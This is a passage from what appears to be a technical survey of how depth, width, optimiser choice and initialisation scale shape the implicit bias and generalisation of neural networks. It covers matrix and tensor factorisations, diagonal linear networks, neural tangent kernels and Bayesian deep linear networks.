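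Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, reached a less favourable result for Adam. The task was to recover a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries, twice the number of degrees of freedom. The model had two factors, and the weights started at a scale of 0.001. All the runs below fitted the measurements almost perfectly:

| Optimiser | Relative error | Effective rank |
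|---|---|---|
| Muon | below 0.0001 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| RMSProp | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adam | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Adam gives larger steps to weights with weak gradients, which weakens the tendency of large singular values to grow faster than small ones. Scalar-Adam instead uses one shared scale for all the weights, and this change alone restores most of that tendency.

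Adam's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating both factors in the same way leaves their product unchanged, and gradient descent still produces the same sequence of products. Adam produces a different sequence because it rescales each coordinate separately. Singh tested a version of Adam whose products are unaffected by the rotation, but which still uses different scales for different rows. This version closed only about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam, so most of the gap comes from the uneven step sizes.

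Muon, which makes all the singular values of an update equal, recovered the matrix almost exactly. Low-rank recovery therefore doesn't require large singular values to grow faster than small ones. But Muon did worse than gradient descent once more than about 4% of the target's squared size lay outside its three largest singular values.

Singh's result is compatible with Shin and Yun's because the two made different comparisons. Singh held the depth at two and varied the optimiser, while Shin and Yun compared different depths under each optimiser. They also used different observations. Each of Singh's random sums involves every entry of the matrix, so the measurements share weights even at depth two, and gradient descent has a low-rank bias that can disappear under Adam. Shin and Yun observed only the diagonal, and in that case a depth-two factorisation has no low-rank bias even under gradient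 descent. Both results are consistent with Adam weakening the bias at a given depth while a third factor still strengthens it. Singh proved that Adam's dependence on coordinates carries over to deeper factorisations, but this does not determine the rank of the solution.

The effect on test error varies too. Singh trained two-factor models to fill in missing values in satellite and aerial images with many colour bands. When the step sizes were chosen from the training data alone, gradient descent had a lower test error than Adam at the same training loss on the two main images. When each optimiser used the step size with the best test result, the better optimiser varied between images. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) found that Adam generalised worse than stochastic gradient descent in deep matrix factorisation with noisy labels.

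Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how changes in the weights alter the model's predictions, removes the effect of depth. With infinitely small steps, the path of the output matrix doesn't depend on how the weights produce it. Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, showed that in matrix completion, a factorisation of any depth then leaves the hidden entries at their starting values, as depth one does. This holds as long as small changes in the weights can move the product in every direction. In the 2×2 example at depth three with α = 0.1, each hidden entry would stay at about 0.0003.

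Their experiments on rank-5 matrices were consistent with this. Gradient descent recovered the hidden entries at depth two or more, while natural gradient descent failed at every depth, even after an extensive search over its settings.

Kerekes and colleagues also checked whether depth helps only because a product of many random matrices is already close to low rank before training. They built two-factor models in which each factor started as a product of several random matrices, so the model began like a six-factor one but gradient descent trained only two factors. This change to the initialisation had a negligible effect on test error compared with changing the number of trained factors.

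## Expressivity and implicit bias together in tensor factorisations

In matrix completion, depth affected only which solution training reached. In tensor factorisations, it also changes what a network of a given width can represent, and theorists have proved results about both effects in the same networks.

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A function of four inputs, each 0 or 1, has one output for each of the 16 input combinations, and these outputs fill a 2×2×2×2 tensor. The training examples are the known entries, and learning the function means filling in the others, as in matrix completion. A black-and-white image of 28×28 pixels likewise corresponds to one entry of a tensor with 784 indices.

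### Two networks for four inputs

Most convolutional networks include pooling steps, which merge the numbers from neighbouring positions into one, for example by keeping the largest. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) studies networks that pool by multiplying. The multiplication also replaces the ReLU as the nonlinear step.

The shallow version pools all the inputs at once. Each hidden unit looks up one number for each input and multiplies the four numbers together, and the output is the sum over the units:

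f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = Σᵣ aᵣ(x₁) bᵣ(x₂) cᵣ(x₃) dᵣ(x₄)

Each term in the sum is a rank-one tensor. The tensor rank of f is the smallest number of such terms that add up to f, which is also the width the shallow network needs. If the values 0 and 1 are written as (1, 0) and (0, 1), looking up a number is the same as multiplying by a weight matrix, so this network has depth two.

The deep version pools two inputs at a time:

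- gⱼ(x₁, x₂) = Σᵣ uⱼᵣ aᵣ(x₁) bᵣ(x₂)
- hⱼ(x₃, x₄) = Σᵣ vⱼᵣ cᵣ(x₃) dᵣ(x₄)
- f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(x₁, x₂) hⱼ(x₃, x₄)

This is a hierarchical tensor factorisation. It has depth three for four inputs and depth log₂ N + 1 for N inputs.

Consider a function that outputs 1 if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise. The deep network can compute it with two units per input in the first layer, one that outputs 1 when the input is 0 and one that outputs 1 when the input is 1. The network multiplies the matching units for x₁ and x₂ and adds the two products, which gives 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. It does the same for x₃ and x₄, then multiplies the two results.

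The shallow network needs four units. The 16 outputs can be arranged in a 4×4 matrix, with a row for each combination of x₁ and x₃ and a column for each combination of x₂ and x₄. A rank-one tensor becomes a rank-one matrix, because aᵣ(x₁)cᵣ(x₃) depends only on the row and bᵣ(x₂)dᵣ(x₄) only on the column. A sum of three such terms therefore has rank at most three, but the neighbour-matching function becomes the identity matrix, which has rank four.

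The difference is small for four inputs, but with N inputs the identity matrix has 2^(N/2) rows. For 32 inputs, the shallow network needs 65,536 hidden units and about 4.3 million parameters, while the deep network still needs a width of two and 250 parameters.

### Almost every deep function is expensive for a shallow network

Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap is typical of deep networks with product pooling. Suppose that each input has M possible values, and let r be the smaller of M and the number of first-layer units per input. If the weights of the deep network come from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability one the function it computes has a tensor rank of at least

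r^(N/2).

A shallow network with fewer units than this cannot compute the function or even approximate it arbitrarily closely. The theorem also covers vector inputs, such as image patches, if M fixed functions first turn each vector into M numbers.

For M = r = 2, the neighbour-matching example is enough to prove the claim about rank. The determinant of the matrix described above is a polynomial in the deep network's weights. Because it is nonzero for the neighbour-matching function, it vanishes only on a set of weights with zero volume. Cohen and colleagues prove the general case by induction over the network's levels, showing that each further level of pooling squares the rank for almost all weights.

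With product pooling, shallow networks cannot efficiently reproduce most of what deep networks compute. Separations based on Telgarsky's sawtooth and Eldan and Shamir's radial function do not establish this, because those functions are specially constructed targets. A deep network can, however, reproduce a shallow one of width Z by using Z units at every position and level, which increases the parameter count only polynomially.

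Weight sharing, which is standard in convolutional networks, makes the gap larger. With shared weights, the shallow network gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs. It therefore cannot compute the neighbour-matching function at any width, because that function gives 1 for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1 but 0 when they are reordered as 0, 1, 0, 1. The deep network can still compute it with shared weights and a width of two.

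These results depend on product pooling, which is unusual in practice. Cohen and Shashua showed in 2016 that the advantage of depth is weaker in convolutional networks with ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling.

The theorem also doesn't bound the distance between the deep network's function and the nearest function that a small shallow network can compute. Suppose the deep network combines a function of (x₁, x₂) with a function of (x₃, x₄), and each, written as a 2×2 matrix, has singular values 1 and 0.01. Their product, arranged as a 4×4 matrix, has singular values 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001, so its rank is four. But a shallow network with one hidden unit can approximate it with a squared error of about 0.02% of its squared norm. Functions this close to low rank may be rare when weights are drawn at random, but they need not be rare after training, because trained weights are not random.

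### How training limits the number of components

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, analysed gradient flow in the shallow network. They call each rank-one term a component and measure its size σ by the product of the lengths of its N vectors. Training preserves the differences between the squared lengths of these vectors, so vectors that start with equal lengths keep equal lengths. Each then has length σ^(1/N), and the same chain-rule argument as for singular values gives

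dσ/dt = N γ σ^(2−2/N),

where γ measures how well the component's direction matches the change in the output that would reduce the loss fastest. As in matrix completion, this favours solutions with only a few large components.

N is the number of inputs here, whereas in the matrix version of this formula it was the number of weight matrices. The network has depth two for any N. Multiplying inputs together has the same effect on the growth rate as multiplying layers together. With four inputs, for example, the exponent is 3/2, the same as for a matrix factorisation of depth four.

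Razin and colleagues tested this on a 10×10×10×10 tensor of rank 5, with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries known. Their network had 1,000 components, enough to represent any tensor of that size. When the initial weights were small enough, only five components grew substantially, and gradient descent recovered the tensor accurately. With fewer known entries, the solutions had a lower rank than the true tensor, so the bias can also lead to solutions that are too simple.

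The proof covers only the first stage of this process. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and assumes that one component starts with a large enough lead over the others. Under these conditions, the output stays close to a rank-one tensor for any chosen length of time if the initial weights are small enough. Gradient flow therefore reaches a rank-one solution if one exists and every path through rank-one tensors leads to it. This guarantee does not extend to targets of higher rank, such as the one in the experiment.

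Later work covers more of the training path and other factorisations. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) describes the full path for a simpler, diagonal model in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025) reviews two analyses of factorisations with extra layers of weights. One found a bias towards low tensor rank. The other found that the Tucker factorisation, which multiplies a core tensor by a matrix along each index, is biased towards low rank along each index separately. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) proposes general conditions for such biases, because most existing proofs apply only to idealised cases.

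### Whether real data have low tensor rank

The bias helps only if functions of low tensor rank fit the data. Razin and colleagues tested whether they do on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They reduced every pixel to black or white and turned each dataset into ten yes-or-no problems, such as whether an image shows a seven. A rank-one tensor for these images has about 1,568 parameters, compared with 60,000 training images in each dataset.

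Rank-one tensors fitted the real data accurately and had low test error. When the experimenters shuffled the labels or replaced the images with noise, rank-one tensors did little better than a constant prediction. Linear functions could not fit the real data accurately, so the result is not simply due to an easy dataset.

This experiment limited the rank directly, using an approximate fitting method. It therefore shows that low-rank solutions exist for these datasets, but not that gradient descent would find them in a large network. The reported test errors are also somewhat too low, because Razin and colleagues capped the largest ones to reduce the influence of outliers.

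### Why the deep network favours nearby inputs

Razin, Maman and Cohen extended the analysis to deep networks with product pooling in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). In the deep network, a local component consists of the weights going into and out of one product at one pooling step. If each step multiplies two numbers, a local component has three weight vectors: one for each of the two numbers and one for the connections to the next layer. Its size grows as

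σ^(2−2/3) = σ^(4/3),

the same exponent as for a matrix factorisation of depth three. The exponent is the same at every level and doesn't change when the network gets deeper. Adding layers therefore doesn't make the competition between local components any sharper. It changes what the components are, and with them the kind of function that needs only a few.

A function's hierarchical rank is the number of local components it needs at each step. For four inputs, the rank at the last step is the smallest number of terms gⱼ(x₁, x₂) hⱼ(x₃, x₄) that add up to f. It equals the rank of the 4×4 matrix of f's values, with a row for each combination of x₁ and x₂ and a column for each combination of x₃ and x₄.

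If this rank is one, then f = g(x₁, x₂) h(x₃, x₄), so changing x₃ or x₄ only rescales f as a function of x₁ and x₂. If f were a table of joint probabilities, the two halves of the input would be statistically independent. With a higher rank, the second half can change how the output depends on the first in more complicated ways. Low hierarchical rank therefore means weak dependence between distant parts of the input.

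The neighbour-matching function has rank one at the last step, because the network can check each pair separately. Now compare a function that outputs 1 if x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄, so that the two halves of the input are identical. Its matrix is the identity, with rank four. For 32 inputs, the two functions need these widths:

| Function | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Each input equals its neighbour (x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄, …) | 65,536 | 2 |
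| The first half equals the second half (x₁ = x₁₇, x₂ = x₁₈, …) | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The two functions differ only in the order of their inputs. Reordering the inputs does not change the tensor rank, so the shallow network's bias favours neither function, whereas the deep network's bias strongly favours the first.

As in the shallow case, the growth formula explains why training should lead to low rank but does not prove that it always does. In the 2022 paper's experiments, local components did grow one after another, and the trained networks had low hierarchical rank.

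### A test on long-range image tasks

Convolutional networks often do badly on tasks that depend on distant parts of an image. The 2022 analysis suggests that this may be because gradient descent favours local functions, rather than because the networks cannot represent the necessary ones, which is the usual explanation. If so, changing the training objective might help without changing the network.

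Razin, Maman and Cohen tested this with ResNets of 18 and 34 layers. They added a term to the loss that rewards strong dependence between distant image regions, and so counteracts the bias towards low hierarchical rank. They used two tasks in which they could control the distance:

- In IsSameClass, the network has to decide whether two small CIFAR-10 photographs, placed up to 160 pixels apart on a larger blank image, belong to the same class.
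- In Pathfinder, it has to decide whether a dashed path connects two points. Longer paths require the network to combine information over greater distances.

Without the extra term, test accuracy fell as the distances grew, towards the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The term greatly improved accuracy on the long-range versions, and on IsSameClass it removed most of the accuracy gap between short and long distances.

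The network was the same with and without the extra term, so its expressivity cannot explain the original failures. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, a bias towards low rank. ResNets use ReLUs and average pooling, which the growth formula does not cover. The extra term also adds useful information about the task, namely that distant regions matter, so it might help even if something else caused the failures. The experiment compared two training objectives rather than deep and shallow networks, so it does not measure the effect of depth.

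### When the bias helps

Depth lets a network represent functions that would need exponential width in a shallow one, but training from small weights keeps the network close to a small subset of the functions it can represent. If that subset contained only functions of low tensor rank, training would not make use of the extra expressivity.

The shallow network is biased towards low tensor rank and the deep network towards low hierarchical rank. A function can have low hierarchical rank and enormous tensor rank, as neighbour matching does. In each network, the corresponding rank is the width a function needs, so a bias towards low rank favours functions that would fit in a much narrower network of the same depth. Depth separations can therefore matter even when every network is wide enough to represent the target. A shallow network with 65,536 hidden units can represent neighbour matching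 on 32 inputs, but it is biased against solutions that use all of those units.

The deep network might still fail to learn the function. With random inputs, all 16 pairs match in only one of every 65,536 examples on average, so most training sets of moderate size would contain no positive examples. The comparison shows which solution the bias favours when there are positive examples to learn from.

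Because the deep network pools neighbours first, its preference suits photographs, where nearby pixels tend to be more closely related than distant ones. The same preference is harmful on IsSameClass at long range. The order of pooling matters as much as the number of layers, because a network that combined x₁ with x₁₇ and x₂ with x₁₈ in its first step would need a width of only two to compare the halves of a 32-input example. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) describes related work that uses tools from quantum physics to characterise which data suit locally connected networks.

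Razin proposes in *Generalization in Deep Learning Through the Lens of Implicit Rank Lowering* that training lowers some notion of rank in every architecture, with a different notion for each. Later studies have found similar effects in several other types of network, according to the thesis, but nobody has identified the right notion of rank for most architectures in current use.

The bias also requires small initial weights, which are practical with product pooling only for a modest number of inputs. In the shallow network, the gradient for one vector of a component contains a factor from each of the others. If there are 784 inputs and each factor is 0.5, their product is about 10^(−236), and training would effectively never start. Larger weights avoid this problem but weaken the bias. In the experiments on 10×10×10×10 tensors, the separation between growing and dormant components became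 less sharp as the initial weights increased.

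## Large initial weights and very wide networks

Matrix and tensor factorisations lose their bias towards low rank as the initial weights grow. Diagonal linear networks are simple enough for an exact calculation of this effect. Such a network predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and each coefficient is a difference of powers,

βᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D,

where D is the depth and training adjusts the u's and v's. The earlier two-parameter example with squares is the case D = 2.

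Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where gradient flow ends if every u and v starts at the same value α. At depth two, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4. If α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small, so Q is roughly a multiple of the sum of squares. Training then ends at the fit with the least Euclidean norm, as in a plain linear model. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, only slightly faster than |z|. If α is tiny, training therefore ends near the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually has few nonzero coefficients.

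Greater depths have the same two limits, with another function in place of q. What depth changes is how small the initial weights must be to approach the second limit. Suppose the only training example has input (0.9, 1) and correct output 1. The fit with the least Euclidean norm is about (0.50, 0.55), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1). The formulas give these values for the first coefficient:

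| Starting value α^D | β₁ at depth 2 | β₁ at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.21 | 0.0008 |
| 10^(−12) | 0.06 | 10^(−9) |

The two coefficients compete as singular values do in a matrix factorisation. At depth two, the first coefficient shrinks only as the tenth root of the starting value, so reducing it to 0.001 would take a starting value of 10^(−30). At depth three, the first coefficient never exceeds about 1,000 times its starting value.

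Woodworth and colleagues proved that models of depth two can require exponentially small initial weights, while polynomially small ones are enough at depth three or more. They suggest that this may explain why a third factor helps in matrix completion.

As α shrinks, gradient flow on the squared error approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values at every depth from two onwards. It therefore does not behave like a small penalty on the squared weights, which at depth D amounts to a penalty on the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D) and favours sparse solutions more strongly as depth increases. Unlike in a plain linear model, gradient flow also does not find the fit whose weights lie closest to their starting values. At depth two, that fit would approach the smallest sum of absolute values much sooner than gradient flow's solution does as α shrinks.

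The choice between the two limits can greatly affect test error. Woodworth and colleagues consider a regression with d coefficients, of which only r are nonzero. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute values generalises well from on the order of r log d examples, while the least-norm fit requires on the order of d. With 1,000 coefficients, five of them nonzero, that is about 35 examples versus 1,000, before constant factors.

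Very small initial weights also slow the start of training, as they do in tensor factorisations. In simulations, training sets close to the minimum size required an extremely small initial scale α, but slightly bigger training sets allowed a much larger α.

### Learning one feature at a time

Training can learn large coefficients before small ones, as it does with singular values. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, calculated how small the initial weights must be for this to happen. In their model each coefficient is a single power, σᵢ = wᵢ^N, at depth N. It starts at σ₀ and approaches its target σᵢ* according to

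dσᵢ/dt = σᵢ^(2−2/N) (σᵢ* − σᵢ).

The first factor is the one that governs singular values in matrix factorisation. Learning is incremental if the larger of two coefficients has almost reached its target before the smaller one has moved much. Suppose that the larger must reach 90% of its target before the smaller reaches 10%. Solving the equation gives the largest starting value that allows this, as a fraction of the smaller target:

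| Larger target ÷ smaller target | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10^(−21) | 0.00009 |

When one target is twice the other, networks of depth two and three can both learn the coefficients one at a time from practical starting values. When the targets differ by 10%, only depth three can. As the ratio r of the targets approaches 1, the largest starting value that allows learning one at a time shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) at depth two, as (r − 1)³ at depth three, and as (r − 1)² at depth four.

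Gissin and colleagues proved that the exponential dependence at depth two also holds for gradient descent with finite steps. They also observed incremental learning in several larger models, including matrix factorisations, linear convolutional networks and a network with squared activations.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, so every coefficient eventually reaches its target and the final solution is the same at every depth. The order in which the coefficients are learned affects the test error only when the data are limited and a few coefficients can fit them.

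### Width can have the same effect as large weights

A wide network can behave as if its initial weights were large even when each of them is small. Woodworth and colleagues studied this in a matrix product UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each and their entries start as random numbers of typical size α. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is α²√k. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ and VVᵀ are sums of squares, which do not cancel, so their size is about α²k. These two matrices determine how fast the product responds to the gradient.

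The outcome therefore depends on α²k rather than on the size of the product. With α = 0.01, a width of 100 gives α²k = 0.01, and training favours a small nuclear norm. A width of one million gives α²k = 100, and training favours the least Euclidean norm, even though the entries of the product start at only about 0.1. To keep the bias towards low rank as the layers get wider, the initial weights must shrink faster than 1/√k.

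The proof covers commuting measurements in the limit of infinite width. The measurements in matrix completion do not commute, but experiments on a 10×10 matrix showed the same change near α²k = 1. Well above that value, the hidden entries stayed at their initial values.

Initialisation scale also matters in nonlinear networks. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network of depth two with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying the standard initial weights by different factors. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. The networks with large initial weights did little better than a linear model on random features, since training only the output layer and leaving the hidden layer random gave 2.7%. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, with the standard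 initialisation close to the point where test error starts to rise.

### Classifiers with one output

For some classifiers, depth makes no difference to the final solution at any initialisation scale. Suppose a linear function can separate two classes perfectly, and training uses the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)), where the label y is 1 or −1. Scaling up a correct classifier always reduces this loss, so the coefficients grow without limit, but the decision boundary depends only on their direction.

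Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a fully connected linear network with one output converges to the same direction at every depth. This direction has the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. With one output, the network's linear map has only one singular value, so depth cannot favour larger singular values over smaller ones.

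The theorem assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. It describes the limit of infinitely long training, so networks of different depths may still differ after a finite amount of training.

The layers must also be fully connected. When trained on the single example (1, 2) with label 1, a fully connected linear network of any depth ends up with coefficients in the direction (1, 2), but a diagonal network of depth two ends up with coefficients in the direction (0, 1). Vardi describes this as a bias of diagonal networks towards sparse classifiers, and notes that linear convolutional networks have a similar bias towards sparsity in the frequency domain.

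In the convolutional case, the strength of the bias depends on depth. The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues covers layers whose filters are as wide as the input. Such a filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient of its input by a number, so the network acts like a diagonal network on frequencies. At depth L, training tends towards a stationary point of the sum of |β̂ᵢ|^(2/L) among classifiers with a given margin, where the β̂ᵢ are the Fourier coefficients of β.

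A classifier with one Fourier coefficient of 1 has the same Euclidean norm as a classifier with two coefficients of 0.71. At depth one, the sum is 1 for both. At depth two, it is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second, and at depth four it is 1 and 1.68. A deeper network is therefore more strongly biased towards classifiers that use few frequencies. This helps if the classes differ in only a few frequencies. However, most practical filters are much narrower than the input, which can change the bias.

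A different optimiser can make depth matter even on a single example. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In one version, every weight shifts by a fixed amount ρ to reach that point. At depth one, this version finds the same widest-margin direction as gradient descent.

In a diagonal network, the result can change with each added layer. Take the example (1, 2) again, with ρ = 1, and suppose that in every layer the weight for the first input starts at 2.5 and the weight for the second at 1.5. At depth two, the second coefficient comes to dominate, because its input is larger. From depth three onwards, the winner is the coefficient with the largest value of

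(input) × (starting weight − ρ)^(L−2),

among those whose weights start above ρ. At depth three, this is 1.5 for the first coefficient and 1 for the second, so the first dominates. Gradient descent favours the second at both depths.

### The infinite-width limit

When training hardly moves the weights from their starting values θ₀, the network's output is almost linear in the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩.

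The entries of the gradient act as fixed features, one for each weight. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, each weight contributes so little that tiny changes to all of them together can fit the data. The linear approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, and this limit is called the kernel regime.

Training then amounts to linear regression on the gradient features, and gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest total change in the weights. Its predictions depend on the features only through their inner products,

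K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩,

which make up the neural tangent kernel. In this regime, depth can influence the solution only through K and the network's initial output.

For a fully connected ReLU network and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the inner product u of the two inputs. It is built from two functions:

κ₀(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π and κ₁(u) = u κ₀(u) + √(1 − u²)/π.

At depth one, K and a second variable, a, both equal u. Each further layer replaces K with K κ₀(a) + κ₁(a), and then a with κ₁(a). For two inputs at right angles, the kernel is 16% of its value for identical inputs at depth two and 23% at depth three. This difference has little effect on which functions the kernels can learn.

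Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, compared the kernels by frequency. A function on a sphere is a sum of waves called spherical harmonics, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. A kernel has one eigenvalue for each frequency k, and frequencies with small eigenvalues are hard for it to learn. For inputs with d coordinates, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel shrink as

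C · k^(−d)

at every depth from two onwards. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by about 1,000, whether the network has two layers or twenty. Only the constant C depends on depth, and it grows roughly as the depth squared. The kernel at depth two is also missing half of the high frequencies, but adding biases to the network restores them.

The rate stays the same because it depends on how the kernel behaves when two inputs are almost identical. For small t, κ₀(1 − t) is about 1 − (√2/π)√t. The square root gives the kernel a sharp peak, which lets it represent high frequencies. κ₁(1 − t) is about 1 − t, so applying κ₁ first changes at most the coefficient of the square root.

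Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved a closely related result for networks with biases. Every kernel has a set of functions that it can represent with a finite norm. On the sphere, this set is the same for ReLU tangent kernels of every depth from two onwards and for the Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖), a standard kernel that does not come from a network.

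In experiments by Bietti and Bach, the kernels also had very similar test accuracy. Each was trained on 50,000 images:

| Kernel | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, depth 2 | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| Tangent kernel, depth 3 | 98.53% | 90.62% |
| Tangent kernel, depth 4 | 98.49% | 90.55% |
| Tangent kernel, depth 5 | 98.46% | 90.50% |
| Laplace kernel | 98.39% | 90.38% |

In a separate test with a limited number of random ReLU units, a depth-two network did better than a depth-three network despite having fewer weights.

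Two kernels can represent the same functions but make different predictions from the same data, because they assign different norms to those functions. The theorems also cover only fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere. If the units output 0 or 1, the eigenvalues of the kernel with random hidden layers do decay more slowly in deeper networks. But gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers of such a network, since their gradients are zero almost everywhere. Bietti and Bach left open whether depth helps convolutional kernels.

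Within this scope, the kernel regime removes most of the advantages of depth. The functions that separate deep networks from shallow ones are no easier to learn with a deep tangent kernel than with a shallow one, apart from constant factors. This agrees with the experiments on hierarchical data, in which deep networks failed to generalise when their weights barely changed during training.

### Depth times data, divided by width

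The kernel limit holds the depth and the number of examples fixed while the width goes to infinity. If all three grow together, depth can still have an effect. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) solves this case exactly for linear networks with one output. It replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference, which starts with a normal distribution over the weights and keeps only the settings that fit the training data exactly.

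Suppose there are P examples and more than P input variables. The examples fix the coefficients along the P directions they span and leave the other directions free. By symmetry, the average coefficient in every free direction is zero, so the average prediction is the least-norm fit at every depth and width.

Depth affects the spread of the coefficients in the free directions. In a plain linear model, the coefficients in different directions are independent, so the data give no information about the free ones. In a deeper network, all the coefficients pass through the same random layers and tend to be large or small together. If the known coefficients are unexpectedly large, the free ones are probably large too.

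How much the network infers in this way depends on one number,

λ = (hidden layers × examples) / width,

when the width is much larger than the other two quantities. Let ν be the average squared size of the known coefficients, divided by the average that the initial distribution implies. The corresponding ratio for the free directions is ν/(1 + t), where t solves

(1 + t) e^(λt) = ν.

If ν = 4, the ratio is 1 at λ = 0, so the network has learned nothing about the free directions. The ratio rises to 2.2 at λ = 1, 3.6 at λ = 10 and 3.9 at λ = 100. As λ tends to infinity, the ratio approaches 4, and the free coefficients then have the same typical size as the known ones. A network with ten hidden layers of width 10,000 and 1,000 examples has λ = 1. Doubling the number of hidden layers has the same effect on λ as doubling the number of examples or halving the width.

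A product of many random matrices has only a few substantial singular values, and their number is roughly the width divided by the number of layers. Heuristically, λ is therefore the number of examples divided by that number. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, the ratio for the free directions reaches ν regardless of the constant of proportionality.

Hanin and Zlokapa argue that this favours deep networks, because the probability of the observed data under the model, a standard Bayesian criterion for comparing models, increases with λ. Adjusting the variance of a shallow network's initial weights to the data can produce the same distribution. The best multiple of the standard variance is ν^(1/depth), which approaches 1 as depth grows, so deeper networks need less adjustment. For ν = 4, the best multiple is 2 at depth two and 1.15 at depth ten.

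This advantage concerns uncertainty more than accuracy. Depth does not change the average prediction, so it does not change that average's test error. A network drawn at random from the distribution has additional error from the spread, and this error grows with depth when ν is above 1. The theory does not cover nonlinear networks or which exact fit gradient descent would choose.

### Narrow layers as a regulariser

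Width can also affect the test error by limiting what a network is able to fit. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed a network of depth two whose hidden units square their inputs. Its output is, up to a constant and a scale factor,

(w₁·x)² + … + (w_p·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = WᵀW.

The rank of the matrix S is at most the width, p. The correct outputs come from a target matrix of the same kind plus random noise. The target's eigenvalues shrink as 1, 2^(−γ), 3^(−γ), …, so a few directions matter much more than the rest.

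With weak weight decay and a number of examples n between d and d², where d is the number of inputs, two effects compete. A narrow network misses the weaker directions of the target, which causes an error proportional to p^(−(2γ−1)). A wider network has spare directions and uses them to fit noise, which causes an error proportional to pd/n. The two are equal, apart from constants, at a width of

p = (n/d)^(1/(2γ)).

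For 400 inputs, 40,000 examples and γ = 1.25, this is about six units. The predicted error rises from there until about 100 units, where the number of weights equals the number of examples and the network can fit the noise exactly. The error then falls again, as in double descent, but for these values it levels off above its minimum.

At the best width, the error shrinks with the number of examples at the fastest rate any method can achieve. Other forms of regularisation can reach the same rate, such as choosing the best strength of weight decay for a sufficiently wide network, or training a network of full width and then removing all but the largest eigenvalues of S. Narrow layers are therefore most useful when nothing else prevents the network from fitting noise.

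Girardin and colleagues derived these results with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous for this problem. The theory describes the weights that minimise the penalised training loss, but does not model how training reaches them. Its predictions closely matched the results of gradient-based training with 400 inputs, even for a network with one hidden unit.

The analysis covers only depth two, but it implies that if a deeper network generalises better than a shallower one with the same parameter count, on noisy data and with little weight decay, part of the improvement may come from its narrower layers.

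## Random networks that happen to fit the data

Guess and Check selects networks in the same way as Hanin and Zlokapa's Bayesian theory, but by brute force. It repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random until the network fits every training example, and then keeps that network.

Guess and Check is hopeless as a practical method. Labels chosen by coin flips match 16 yes-or-no examples about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. But it is a good control experiment because it does not favour any of the weight settings that fit. If a deeper or wider network generalises better under Guess and Check, the reason must be the architecture, not gradient descent. The architecture determines how much of the weight space each function occupies. Expressivity is a weaker property because it only requires a function to occupy some of that space.

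According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well. If that is true, gradient descent needs no special bias to find a solution that generalises well.

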